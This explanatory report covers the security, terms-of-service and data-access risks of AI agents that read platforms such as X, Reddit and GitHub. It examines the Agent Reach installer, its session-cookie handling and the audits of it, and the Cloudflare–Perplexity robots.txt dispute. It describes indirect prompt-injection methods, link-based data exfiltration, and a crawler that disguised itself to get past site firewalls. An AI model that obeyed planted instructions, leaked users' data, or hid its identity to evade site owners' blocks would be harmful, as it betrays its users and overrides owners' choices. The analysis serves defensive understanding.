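# AI agents reading social, code and video platforms: security, terms-of-service and data-access risks

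## How an agent reads a platform, and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools, such as a web search or a shell command, to carry out a task. Many of the tasks people give to agents depend on what other people have posted online, such as complaints on Reddit, arguments on X, transcripts of YouTube videos, and bug reports on GitHub, where programmers host and discuss code. Each platform has its own interface and rules about automated visitors, so developers have built aggregated channels, which are single tools or services that let an agent reach many platforms. One example is Agent Reach, an installer that covers more than a dozen platforms. A single search command may retrieve content in several different ways, which differ in legal standing and in the danger to the user.

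### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent what people say about a certain pair of headphones. The host, which is the application the user types into, combines the developer's instructions, the names and descriptions of the available tools, and the question into one text for the model. The model cannot open a web page by itself, so it produces a short structured request that names a tool, such as a Reddit search, and includes the name of the headphones. The host passes the request to a backend, the program or service that fetches data from the platform or another source. The backend returns post titles, comments, usernames and links as text. The host adds that text to the conversation and runs the model again on the whole conversation. The model may then answer, or it may call another tool to open a thread or follow a link from a comment.

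Most of the security problems start at that last step, because strangers wrote the comments and their words now help determine what the agent does next.

Much of this traffic follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard released in November 2024 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent in the standard's format. The project's July release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports close to half a billion downloads a month for its main software kits. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the model can find and invoke tools automatically, and a human "should" always be able to refuse a call. "Should" marks a recommendation, so an application that never asks the user still conforms. In MCP's architecture, the full conversation history stays with the host, which connects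 to each server through a separate client. This keeps servers from reading one another's data, but text from all of them still ends up together inside the model.

Skills, the other common way to extend an agent, are files of instructions, sometimes with scripts attached, that tell the agent when and how to use a tool. According to the format's site, Agent Skills, the agent first loads only each skill's name and description, then reads and follows the full instructions when a task matches, running the attached code if needed. The agent is supposed to obey a skill, unlike a comment it fetches. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* warns that a malicious skill can direct the model to send data out, and advises users to install skills only from sources they trust.

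### Four routes to the same post

The headphone comments can reach the agent in four ways.

The official API is the interface a platform offers to programs, under its own terms, limits and prices. A developer registers an application and receives a credential to include in every request. The platform can then identify the application and, if a user has authorized it, that user's account. Whoever runs the backend holds the credential, on a company's server or in a file on the user's computer. If the application causes problems, the platform can slow it down or cut it off without affecting anyone else.

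A backend can instead request the public page shown to signed-out visitors, without sending a credential. The platform receives a network address and the name the visiting program gives itself, which may be false. Site owners can state in a file named robots.txt which automated visitors may fetch which pages, but compliance is voluntary. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) notes that agents do not consistently respect the file. Scraping is the automated collection of content from pages or interfaces that the platform does not offer for that purpose.

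Some content appears only after login. To read it, the agent can operate the user's own browser, or the user can give the backend a copy of the credential that keeps the browser logged in, so that both hold it. Either way, the platform receives the user's own credential and attributes the requests to the user, though it may suspect a program from their speed or pattern.

In the remaining route, the agent does not contact the platform when the user asks a question, but requests an existing copy of the material from an intermediary, such as a search engine, a data vendor or an archive. The platform received the intermediary's requests when the material was collected, but may have no record of the user. The user or the developer has at most a key to the intermediary's service. The agent usually cannot tell whether the intermediary got its copy by license, through the API or by scraping, or whether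 the author has since edited or deleted the post.

### Cookies, tokens and the power to write

When a person logs in, the site gives the browser a session cookie, a secret that the browser sends back with every request. Whoever holds the cookie can act as the logged-in user, which normally includes reading private messages, posting, following and deleting, although some sites require the password again before the most sensitive changes. A user who wants an agent only to search cannot limit the cookie to searching.

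An access token is a credential issued to a program. The platform can limit it to a list of permitted data and actions, known as scopes, and give it an expiry date. The user can revoke it without affecting other logins. A token that permits only searches of public posts is of little use to a thief. Most tokens, like cookies, still work for anyone who holds them, so the added security comes from limits that someone has to set.

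The US National Security Agency (NSA) reports in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that many MCP implementations omit authentication entirely, and that those with it often fail to distinguish permission to read from permission to create, change or delete. With GitHub's MCP server, according to the NSA, users grant blanket access, so tools may read and write across all their repositories, public and private. Under the protocol's July revision, released two months after the NSA's guidance, clients may no longer reuse credentials across authorization servers, according to the Model Context Protocol announcement, but what a credential permits still depends on its scopes.

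Writing to a platform means changing something on it, such as by posting, sending a message or editing code. An agent that can only read is safer, but it can still leak information. When it reads private messages, it copies them into the model's working text. Every request for a web page also sends the page's address, which can contain data. If the agent can open any link, it can pass information to the owner of the linked site even without permission to post.

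### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model has no partition between commands and data like the one a database can have. Software turns the whole conversation into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts what comes next. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that the same layers of the network process the developer's instructions, the user's question and a fetched page, although these deserve different levels of trust. Developers label each passage with its role, such as user or tool output, and train models to rank some roles above others, but the labels help only as far as the model keeps track of them.

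*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how well models use role labels to tell whose text they are reading. The researchers trained simple classifiers on models' internal activations, using identical web text under different role labels so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied the classifiers to a short conversation about gardening, where the style of the text outweighed its label. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with 85% probability under the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when everything was labeled as the user's words. This test used one small open model, gpt-oss-20b, but the researchers found the same pattern in others. In 1,000 attempts to make agents send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured role confusion was lowest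 to 70% where it was highest.

Better training may shrink this confusion. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, proved that it cannot guarantee complete protection while instructions and data share one internal representation. Part of their argument imagines an ideal observer who must tell, from that representation alone, whether a passage came from a trusted source. If both sources are equally likely, the observer's lowest possible error rate is

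½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when trusted and untrusted text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 when the two distributions do not overlap. The error is zero only without overlap. At the input there is always overlap, because a word like "you" gets the same vector whoever wrote it. For the deeper layers the authors assume overlap and do not derive it, which is the step to press on for anyone who doubts how far the theorem reaches. The theorem also puts no figure on how often attacks succeed, and it does not cover systems in which a separate program outside the model decides which tool calls may go ahead.

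Indirect prompt injection exploits the missing boundary. An attacker places instructions in content that an agent will read, to make it act for someone other than its user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and listed social media posts and code repositories as places to plant such text. In the headphones example, the attacker only needs to post a comment in a thread that the search is likely to return, and needs no access to the user's computer or account. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider can get it to use privileges the outsider lacks.

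Current models ignore most planted instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But attackers can try repeatedly, and if attempts were independent, a hundred at 0.5% each would give about a 39% chance of at least one success. Newer models do better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports from Anthropic's own documentation that no attack worked on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, while on a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers still succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts. That is a large improvement, but the contents of these tests were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker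 can keep changing the attack.

### Three conditions for data theft

How much harm a successful injection does depends on what the agent can reach. The software developer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", reduced the risk of data theft to three conditions. An agent is exposed, wrote Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, when it combines:

- access to private data
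- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data away, which security researchers call exfiltration

One account can meet all three conditions. A social media account has private messages, a feed and replies full of strangers' text, and the ability to post or send messages. A code-hosting account may have private repositories, public issues that anyone can file, and the ability to publish comments or propose changes to code. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* uses the conditions to explain an attack on GitHub's official MCP server, which combined all three. The user may have granted each permission for a sensible reason. The conditions can also come from separate tools, such as one that reads email, one that searches Reddit and one that opens links, because their outputs enter the same conversation. An agent that reads public pages without logging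 in, and has no other tools or private files, lacks the first condition and has little to steal.

Willison advises removing at least one condition, usually the agent's ability to send data out. Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI began rolling out in June 2026, limits the outbound requests ChatGPT can make. It does not stop injections from appearing in cached pages or uploaded files, where they can still affect the accuracy of an answer, according to OpenAI's help page, which Willison quotes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. Such limits are also easy to get slightly wrong. Claude's page-fetching tool would open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, plus links on pages it had already fetched. In July 2026 Willison described how the researcher Ayush Paul exploited the permission to follow links. Paul's test site led the agent through a series of links, and the choice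 of links spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. The site showed the hostile page only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude. Anthropic has since closed the gap.

Asking the user to approve each step does not reliably stop dangerous commands. In an August 2026 Anthropic study, summarized by Willison, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval prompts, and only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic's automatic reviewer would have blocked 89% of those commands. In a separate evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the reviewer switched on. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and he doubts that any such reviewer could catch a harmful software package that the agent installs during ordinary work. He prefers to keep dangerous data and tools out of the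 agent's reach. Similarly, David C recommends that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An agent reading Reddit comments would then have only the privileges of an anonymous stranger.

The comments can still be false. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not prevent all harm, because false data can influence an agent's tool calls. Twenty fake reviews of the headphones could reverse the agent's answer even if none of them contained an instruction.

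### Four questions for each case

Four questions apply whenever an agent reads a platform. Did the platform's terms, its technical barriers and the law permit access? Whose credentials did the agent use, and what else did they allow? What could the content make the agent do? Was the result accurate? Each question needs its own answer, because an agent with a paid API contract can still be misled by a planted comment, and a scraper that breaks a site's terms can still copy every post accurately.

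## Agent Reach: one installer for more than a dozen platforms

Agent Reach is a free, open-source installer by a developer who goes by Panniantong on GitHub, where the project has been available since February 2026. It sets up other people's programs, at least one for each platform, and gives the agent a skill file that explains how to use them. The project had about 113,700 GitHub stars on 24 November 2026, according to Star History's *Panniantong/Agent-Reach* (2026), which draws on GitHub's data. Users star projects to bookmark or recommend them, so the count does not measure how many people run the tool or have given it a login.

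### Why it spread

A developer who wants an agent to read several platforms faces a different obstacle on each. Agent Reach's README (the front page of a code project) from spring 2026 lists the main ones. X charges $0.005 for each post a program reads, and the README estimates that moderate use costs about $215 a month, which would buy 43,000 posts. Reddit blocks requests from server addresses. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese lifestyle platform, requires a login to browse, and the Chinese video site Bilibili blocks servers and foreign visitors. Someone also has to find, install and configure a program for each site. Agent Reach's developer estimates that getting an agent to read X alone can take half a day.

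To install Agent Reach, the user types one sentence to the agent, which carries out the remaining steps. Andrew points out in *Agent-Reach Review*, a June 2026 blog post, that the main coding agents had by then begun to read skill files in a standard format, so a single installer could serve all of them.

Reading X this way is free because the backend uses the interface behind X's website, with the user's login, instead of the paid API. This approach also puts the user's account at risk.

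### How a search reaches the backend

Suppose the user from the headphones example has installed Agent Reach. The question matches the skill's description, so the agent reads the full skill file, which lists the installed programs and their commands. The agent chooses the Reddit program, runs a search in the shell and receives posts as text. Agent Reach's own code isn't involved in the search, because for each platform it only checks whether the backend is present and working. A diagnostic command, "doctor", runs all the checks and reports which channels are available.

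The developer calls this scaffolding. A user can replace one backend without touching the others. Andrew argues that this design lets a single maintainer cover so many platforms, because most of the work happens in projects that have their own maintainers.

The lack of a common checkpoint weakens security. If every request passed through Agent Reach, the developer could block posting commands or mark fetched text as untrusted before the model read it. Instead, each backend is installed with all its commands, and only the model's judgment and the host's permission settings limit their use.

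The backends changed during 2026, so this table combines the spring README with the English README of 6 June (Agent Reach, 2026). Where the table gives no date, the June README lists no replacement for the spring backend.

| Platform | Backend | Credential |
|---|---|---|
| X | xreach in spring, twitter-cli by 6 June | None for single posts, session cookie for search and timelines |
| Reddit | Reddit's public data pages and the Exa search service in spring, rdt-cli by 6 June | None in spring, session cookie by 6 June |
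| YouTube | yt-dlp | None |
| GitHub | gh, GitHub's own command-line program | None for public repositories, GitHub login for private ones |
| Xiaohongshu | xiaohongshu-mcp in spring, xhs-cli by 6 June | Session cookie |
| Bilibili | yt-dlp | None |
| LinkedIn | Jina Reader for public pages, linkedin-scraper-mcp for full profiles | None for public pages, the user's login for full profiles |
| Douyin (short videos) | douyin-mcp-server | None |
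| Weibo (microblogs) | mcp-server-weibo | None |
| WeChat articles | wechat-article-for-ai and miku_ai | None |
| V2EX (technology forum) | The site's public interface | None |
| Xiaoyuzhou (podcasts) | Whisper speech recognition, hosted by Groq | Free Groq key |
| Other web pages | Jina Reader | None |
| Web search | Exa | None |
| RSS feeds | feedparser | None |

Most channels need no login, and using only those avoids nearly all of the credential risk. Even without a login, the operators of Jina Reader and Exa receive the page addresses and search terms, because both are online services.

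In these two READMEs, each platform has a preferred backend, and it is up to the user to change it. Reddit was a partial exception in spring, because a search through Exa still worked when Reddit refused a direct request. By-Reach, a public fork (a separately developed copy of the project), names a first program and one fallback for X, Reddit, YouTube and several other sites. The agent tries the fallback once if the first program returns an error, an empty result or an access challenge. This keeps a search working when one program breaks, but it can also change whose credentials the agent uses and where the text comes from in the middle of a task.

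Agent Reach also stopped advertising posting. On 6 June its README still listed posting to X and Xiaohongshu among the features that a login unlocks. RepoDaily's *Agent-Reach Explained* (2026), dated 17 June, describes version 1.4.x as giving agents "read and search access", and Andrew also calls the tool read and search only. But the installer still puts posting commands on the computer, because its backends include them. Version 0.8.5 of twitter-cli can post, reply, delete, like and follow, and version 0.4.1 of rdt-cli can comment, vote and subscribe. Both come with their own skill files, which give agents instructions for using them.

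### The path of a session cookie

When the user logs in to X, the browser stores a session cookie. The June README recommends exporting it with a browser extension and sending the text to the agent. The agent then runs a configuration command, and Agent Reach saves the cookie in a file in the user's home folder. Agent Reach can also take cookies directly from a browser on the same computer.

According to its documentation, the backend twitter-cli finds a login itself by looking for X credentials in the command's settings, then in its own saved copy, and then in the browser. It keeps every X cookie it finds in the browser in a file for 24 hours, then fetches new ones. For Reddit, rdt-cli reuses a similar file for seven days before returning to the browser. Both programs send the cookies to their platforms with each request.

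One login can therefore exist in the browser, in Agent Reach's file and in the backend's file. Deleting one copy does little, because the backend may take another from the browser. A user who suspects the login was stolen has to end the session at the platform, normally by logging out.

Pasting the cookie into the chat leaves another copy in the conversation. The developer promises in the README that cookies stay on the user's machine and that nobody uploads them. For a pasted cookie, this is true only if the model also runs on that machine. With a hosted model, the application sends the conversation, including the cookie, to the company that runs the model. In March, the security firm Snyk rated the skill's handling of credentials a high risk because the skill leads the agent to copy secrets word for word into commands (*agent-reach*, 2026). Extracting the cookie directly from the browser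 keeps it out of the chat, as long as no command prints it, but requires giving a program access to the browser's saved logins.

According to Andrew, Agent Reach's configuration file has permissions that let only its owner read or change it. The copy that twitter-cli saves has the same permissions. They protect against other people with accounts on the same computer and against services that run under a different account. They do not protect against other programs that the same user runs, because the operating system checks which user started a program, not what the program is for. A malicious package from an unrelated project could open either file, and so could the agent. If a planted Reddit comment caused the agent to read one of the files and include its contents in a web address, the permissions would not prevent it.

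The documentation for espai, a tool that lets an agent operate the user's real browser, warns that any process running as the user can drive the logged-in browser through it. A saved copy of a cookie can also be less safe than the original. On a Mac, Chrome encrypts its cookies with a key that other programs can obtain only with the user's authorization. The documentation for twitter-cli mentions only file permissions as protection for the copy the tool saves.

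Running the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with its own files, would keep it away from the user's other documents. But the cookie would have to be in the sandbox for the backend to log in.

### Does a secondary account help?

Andrew reports that the project advises using a throwaway account and keeping the main one out of the agent's reach. This is worth doing for the user, because a new account has no long history of private messages to steal and few followers to deceive, and its owner loses little if the platform closes it. But an agent under hostile control can still read the user's local files, and it can still post spam or abuse that harms other people.

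The separation can also fail without the user noticing. By default, twitter-cli scans every Chrome profile on the computer, and rdt-cli tries each installed browser and uses the first that has valid cookies. Someone who is logged in to the secondary account in one profile and the main account in another may give the agent the main account's login by mistake. Running the agent under its own user account on the computer, where the user has never logged in to the main platform account, would keep the two logins apart more reliably.

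A throwaway account limits what a user loses if caught, but it does not make the access permitted. Andrew notes that X, Xiaohongshu, Bilibili and LinkedIn all forbid automated access with cookies in their terms, and those terms apply to the second account too. Where a platform allows one account per person or requires a real identity, opening another is itself a breach. A user who opens one in anticipation of a ban would also find it hard to claim ignorance of the rule.

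### What the auditors found

ClawHub is a registry of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Several people have published repackaged copies of the Agent Reach skill there, and ClawHub has posted audits of them. ClawScan (2026), the software behind the registry's checks, runs automated scanners over a skill's files and can pass the evidence to a language model for a verdict. It assessed only the text of the instructions and the registry entry, and did not run Agent Reach or examine the backends or the installer.

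ClawHub's *Agent Reach* (2026), an audit dated 10 May, gives the verdict "suspicious". ClawHub's undated audit of another copy reaches the same three main findings and rates the severity of each.

**Cookie handling (high).** The skill requests live session cookies and offers to extract them from the browser. It does not make clear which cookies it takes, how it protects them or how the user can revoke them. For X, the twitter-cli backend takes every cookie it finds for the site, according to its documentation, which warns that cookies give full access to the account.

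**Unpinned code (high).** The skill has the agent install the latest code from the project's main branch, then run an installer that adds more programs. Because the installation isn't pinned (fixed to one exact version), the developers can change the code after the audit, and the changed code will receive the cookies. This is clear from the installation command, so no test run is needed to confirm it.

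**Posting without confirmation (medium).** The skill includes a command that publishes an image post on Xiaohongshu, and it doesn't tell the agent to ask the user first. The file alone doesn't show how often an agent would post without asking, because many hosts prompt the user before running a shell command and the model might check with the user anyway.

A lesser finding in the May audit is that tools, services and credentials stay on the computer after setup, with no guidance on removing them. According to Andrew, the original project had an uninstall command by June, so its users may find removal easier than users of the copy.

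ClawHub's *Agent Reach.Bak* gives the results of checking another copy with SkillSpector, a scanner by the chipmaker NVIDIA. Ordinary phrases such as "research" and "find information" trigger the skill, so an agent may load it for questions unrelated to social media. The skill's instructions say that the user only provides cookies and the agent does everything else, but they don't mention how valuable cookies are to a thief. On the same page, all 66 antivirus vendors found the copy clean. This is consistent with the other findings, because antivirus software looks for malicious code, while those findings concern the power that even a legitimate tool requires.

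The skills.sh directory publishes reports from outside security firms on the skills it lists, including two on Agent Reach dated 29 May. Socket's *agent-reach* (2026) calls a copy of the skill suspicious but reports no confirmed malware. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *agent-reach* (2026) rates a copy high risk and notes that the skill's instructions do not separate untrusted web content from the agent's own instructions. These verdicts agree with ClawHub's, but the agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems because the auditors all read much the same text.

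Some of the findings concern problems introduced by the people who copied the tool. A copy that ClawHub audited on 30 April required a key for a separate service, SkillBoss, but its registry entry did not declare this requirement. Another copy, which Gen Agent Trust Hub examined on 4 April, downloaded and reinstalled the tool before every use, so any change to the project would reach users the next time they ran it. Anyone who installs from a registry has to trust the repackager as well as the original developer.

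### Installation by following a web page

Users usually install Agent Reach by pasting a sentence into their agent that contains the address of a guide on GitHub. The agent fetches the guide and follows its steps, which include downloading code, running it and asking the user for logins. Updates work the same way. OpenClaw users must first switch to a profile that allows the agent to run shell commands, and the agent keeps that ability until they switch back.

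Model developers train agents to ignore instructions in fetched pages, but here the user asks the agent to follow a fetched guide. The maintainer, anyone else with permission to change the project, or a thief who steals one of their passwords can edit the guide and so direct the agents of everyone who installs or updates later. Snyk rightly lists this risk separately from hostile posts, because an agent that resists every planted comment would still follow the guide. None of the audits reports any tampering.

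Andrew advises users to pin the guide to a commit, a saved state of the project whose identifier changes if its contents do. The agent then always reads the same text, but the programs it installs from the guide can still change unless the guide specifies their exact versions too. If users pin everything, they get no security fixes until someone updates the versions by hand, and backends for platforms that keep changing soon stop working.

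The FAQ in the spring README and Andrew's review both give a short command that installs "agent-reach" from PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. That name now belongs to an unrelated project, agent-reach 0.1.0, which appeared on PyPI on 2 August 2026. A person or an agent that follows the older instructions today will install another developer's code instead of Agent Reach.

By its own description, the newer tool is more cautious. It installs channels one at a time, lists only RSS and YouTube in its index, and prevents a channel's description file from supplying shell commands. But someone malicious could have registered the name just as easily, and PyPI warns on the page that it distributes packages but does not audit them.

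### The project's safeguards

Agent Reach's documentation includes several assurances, among them that cookies are stored locally. This addresses the concern that the developer collects users' cookies, and no audit found evidence of that. ClawHub complained instead about which cookies the tool reads and how users can revoke them.

Safe mode lists the system packages that Agent Reach needs and leaves the user to install them. A dry run previews every step, including changes to skill files and settings, without carrying any out. Both help prevent surprises, but they are options of the installer, so the agent has already downloaded and started the unpinned code by the time the user sees the list. The user also can't tell from a list of program names whether the current version of each is sound. Neither option changes what the agent can do after installation, so the finding about posting still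 applies.

Anyone can inspect the code, which helps a user who reviews one version and installs exactly that version, as ClawHub recommends. A user who installs from the main branch may get code that no one has reviewed. The developer writes in the spring README that the project was "entirely vibe-coded", meaning an AI model wrote the code on request, and apologizes for rough edges. Andrew adds that it has no test suite.

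ClawHub recommends separating the posting commands from the reading commands and requiring the user's explicit confirmation before any public action. Separation is the stronger protection, given how few testers in Anthropic's study refused a dangerous command when asked. But it is hard to achieve with these backends, because the documentation for twitter-cli and rdt-cli describes no read-only mode, and a session cookie cannot be limited to reading in any case.

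### By-Reach and managed services

By-Reach, the fork with the ordered fallbacks, was at test release 2.0.0b1 when its developer published the current description. It keeps Agent Reach's idea but makes installation stricter. The default command only diagnoses the system and changes nothing until the user authorizes it. General web pages go through a single program, byCLI, and if it fails, the agent must stop and report that. The developer also states that By-Reach does not automate sign-in, read browser cookies or inject credentials.

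That statement is about By-Reach's own code, but its first choices for X and Reddit are still twitter-cli and rdt-cli, which both read browser cookies. By-Reach tells users to supply X credentials explicitly with each command. Because twitter-cli checks for those credentials first, a user who supplies them can keep it from reading the browser's cookies. If the user forgets, twitter-cli falls back on its saved copy or the browser. For Reddit, rdt-cli documents only two sources of a login, its own saved file and the browser. A By-Reach user can therefore end up with the same copies of browser cookies as an Agent Reach user. By-Reach's main improvement is that the user has to approve changes to the system before they happen.

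A managed service keeps the platform's login off the user's computer. Andrew compares Agent Reach with Composio, a paid service that handles sign-in for more than 250 integrations. With OpenTweet, a smaller service for X, the user connects an X account to the service and gives the local program only an OpenTweet key. Someone who steals the key can do only what OpenTweet offers, and the user can replace the key without logging out of X.

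However, OpenTweet can post and delete, so a hijacked agent could still do visible damage. The user must also trust the company, which is a more attractive target than one laptop because it holds access to many people's accounts. If a service connects through the platform's official sign-in, it holds an access token that the platform can limit and the user can revoke. If it relies on copied cookies behind the scenes, the same problem remains on someone else's server.

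## Cloudflare and Perplexity: whether an agent must obey robots.txt

Most of Agent Reach's channels work without a login. That protects the user's accounts, but the site's owner may still not want programs to read the pages. Owners usually state this in a robots.txt file. In August 2025 Cloudflare, which delivers and filters traffic for a large share of websites, accused the AI search company Perplexity of ignoring these files and disguising its requests when sites blocked them. Perplexity replied that fetching a page to answer a user's question is not crawling, so rules written for crawlers do not apply.

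### How robots.txt works

Martijn Koster devised the file in 1994. In 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published a formal version. A short file might contain:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /help/
```

The first group covers every automated visitor that has no group of its own, and lets it fetch anything outside /drafts/. ExampleBot has its own group and follows only that one. It may fetch only pages under /help/, because when two rules conflict, the one with the longest matching path applies.

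*Robots Exclusion Protocol (REP)* (Koster, 2022), the standard for robots.txt, requires a crawler that downloads the file to follow every rule it can parse. If a server error keeps the crawler from reading the file, it must assume the whole site is off limits, though it may drop that assumption after a long period, such as 30 days. If the file has no group of rules for the crawler and no general group, no rules apply.

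These requirements bind only developers who choose to follow the standard. The server does not check whether a visitor has read robots.txt, so a program that skips the file still gets the page. Koster writes that the rules "are not a form of access authorization" and tells owners to protect pages with a real security measure, such as a login. Listing a private path in the file also reveals that the path exists.

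A site owner who wants to block visitors needs a firewall, which checks each request's network address, claimed name and other traits against a set of rules and can withhold the page. Cloudflare accused Perplexity of ignoring robots.txt and, more seriously, of getting around firewalls.

### Cloudflare's test

Some Cloudflare customers complained that Perplexity could still get their content after they had barred it in robots.txt and set firewall rules against its two declared programs, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe how Cloudflare investigated. The company bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed, barred all automated visitors in robots.txt and added firewall rules against Perplexity's declared programs. When its staff asked Perplexity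 about the domains, they received detailed answers about the content.

According to the post, when a site blocked the declared program, a second one fetched the page while presenting itself as Chrome on a Mac. It used network addresses outside Perplexity's published range and switched between them. Cloudflare attributed 20 to 25 million requests a day to the declared program and 3 to 6 million to the disguised one, across tens of thousands of domains. When Cloudflare blocked the disguised program too, Perplexity's answers became vaguer and drew on other websites.

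Unlike Perplexity, ChatGPT's fetcher, ChatGPT-User, read robots.txt in the same test and stopped. When the testers removed the rule and showed a block page instead, it stopped again, and no other program tried to fetch the page. Cloudflare took Perplexity off its list of verified bots and added rules to block Perplexity's disguised traffic.

Because the domains were new, it is hard to argue that Perplexity had the pages from an older copy. But Cloudflare's staff triggered the fetches by asking questions as users, so the test doesn't show that Perplexity was collecting pages in bulk. The daily totals are less certain than the test result because they depend on Cloudflare's method of recognizing the disguised program, which the post describes only as a mix of machine learning and network signals. Cloudflare sells bot blocking and had announced new controls on AI crawlers a month earlier.

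### Perplexity's reply

Perplexity first disputed the numbers. It said, as quoted in TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*, that Cloudflare had mistaken 3 to 6 million daily requests from BrowserBase, a company that rents out cloud browsers, for Perplexity's. Perplexity said it used BrowserBase only for specialized tasks and made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through it. On those figures, at most 1.5% of the disguised traffic was Perplexity's. That would be a serious error by Cloudflare, but it would not explain why Perplexity's own answers included content from the test domains.

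Perplexity also objected to the rule. According to Search Engine Land's *AI search fight*, it described its visits as real-time fetches like those of a browser or an email client, and said that rules designed for traditional crawlers should not govern it. Montti reports that Perplexity also said Cloudflare's systems cannot tell helpful assistants from harmful scrapers and so risk blocking legitimate traffic.

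Even if a user's request exempts a program from robots.txt, it doesn't justify hiding the program's identity to regain access after a firewall has blocked it. Cloudflare's customers had blocked Perplexity-User, the program Perplexity uses for fetches that users request, by name, so they had not mistaken an assistant for a scraper. Site owners can make that choice only if the program is accurately identified, which Perplexity later declined to do for its shopping agent on Amazon.

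### One fetch or hundreds

It is unclear from the robots.txt standard whether fetching a page at a user's request counts as crawling. Koster defines crawlers as "automated clients", which would include Perplexity-User. But his example is a search engine that follows links to build an index, and the stated concern is the inconvenience to owners when crawlers visit an entire site.

Bulk collection differs from a single fetch on request. A bulk crawler chooses its own pages, takes as many as it can and stores them for later use. In the simplest user-requested case, a person pastes in a link, and the program opens that one page and uses the text in one answer. The timing differs too. Cloudflare reported that traffic from ChatGPT-User in July 2025 rose and fell in a daily cycle, as it would if people's questions were driving it.

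Much of this difference disappears when an agent does research. Suppose the question about headphones leads an agent to open 300 pages. The user named none of them, and the agent found many by following links, as a crawler does. If the pages are on 300 sites, each site gets one extra visit, but if they are all threads on one forum, that forum gets a small crawl within minutes. The traffic might still follow a daily cycle, because people ask more questions during the day. That cycle shows only that people started the process, and is little help in estimating the load on any one site.

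The comparison with a browser is also weak because a person who opens a page may see its ads, while an agent usually retrieves only the text. One such visit costs the site's owner almost nothing, but agent traffic is growing fast. Traffic from agents that act on the web, for instance by clicking links and filling in forms, grew 7,851% in a year, according to the security firm HUMAN Security, cited by Fortune (2026).

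Perplexity's argument is therefore convincing when the user supplies a link, but weak when software chooses hundreds of pages for a search. Limiting the number of pages fetched per site would address the load better than asking whether a human started the task, but it would not address what happens to the text afterwards. Cloudflare now tries to cover that separately with a policy published in July 2026. According to PPC Land, the policy distinguishes bots that store nothing, bots that index and quote with a link, and bots that reproduce content in full.

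### What AI companies now promise

The large companies accept robots.txt for automatic crawling. Google says its common crawlers always respect the file. OpenAI lets site owners use it to control GPTBot, which gathers training data, and OAI-SearchBot, which supports ChatGPT's search results. The companies disagree about whether agents must obey the file when a user requests the fetch.

| Company | Fetcher | Stated policy on robots.txt | Date |
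|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | Rules "may not apply" | Changed 9 December 2025 |
| Anthropic | Claude-User | Obeys | Clarified 25 February 2026 |
| Google | Google-Agent | Generally ignores | Added 20 March 2026 |
| Perplexity | Perplexity-User | Generally ignores | Reported August 2026 |

OpenAI made its change four months after Cloudflare had cited ChatGPT as an example of good behavior. PPC Land compared versions of OpenAI's documentation and found that, until the change, it had listed ChatGPT-User among the programs that site owners could control through robots.txt. OpenAI and Google now both give the same reason as Perplexity, that a user started the request.

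Anthropic also promises not to bypass CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to screen out programs. Its commitment on robots.txt covers three bots, one each for training, search and user requests. Its documentation deals separately with the browsers it hosts for Claude, which identify themselves as Claude-Agent.

A site owner who uses robots.txt to block both OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User disappears from ChatGPT's search answers, but ChatGPT-User may keep fetching pages anyway, as Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* points out. Blocking crawlers can also reduce human traffic. Researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers who did so lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, according to PPC Land.

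### How far bots comply

TollBit, a company that monitors bots and sells content licenses for publishers, reported that bots ignored robots.txt about 30% of the time on average in late 2025, and that ChatGPT-User did so up to 42% of the time, according to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*. For the first half of 2026, TollBit reported that about 15% of identified AI page fetchers on the European sites it discussed had reached pages those sites disallowed. These figures don't show an improvement, because the 2025 figures measure how often bots ignored the file and the 2026 figure measures the share of fetchers that did.

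ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each opened disallowed pages on almost half of the European sites whose robots.txt files named them, according to Search Engine Journal. TollBit counts every such request as a bypass, whether or not the bot's operator has promised to obey robots.txt, so some of these bots broke no commitment. PPC Land notes that a bot can also have a low bypass count because few sites disallow it, and that only 9% of European sites disallow Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America.

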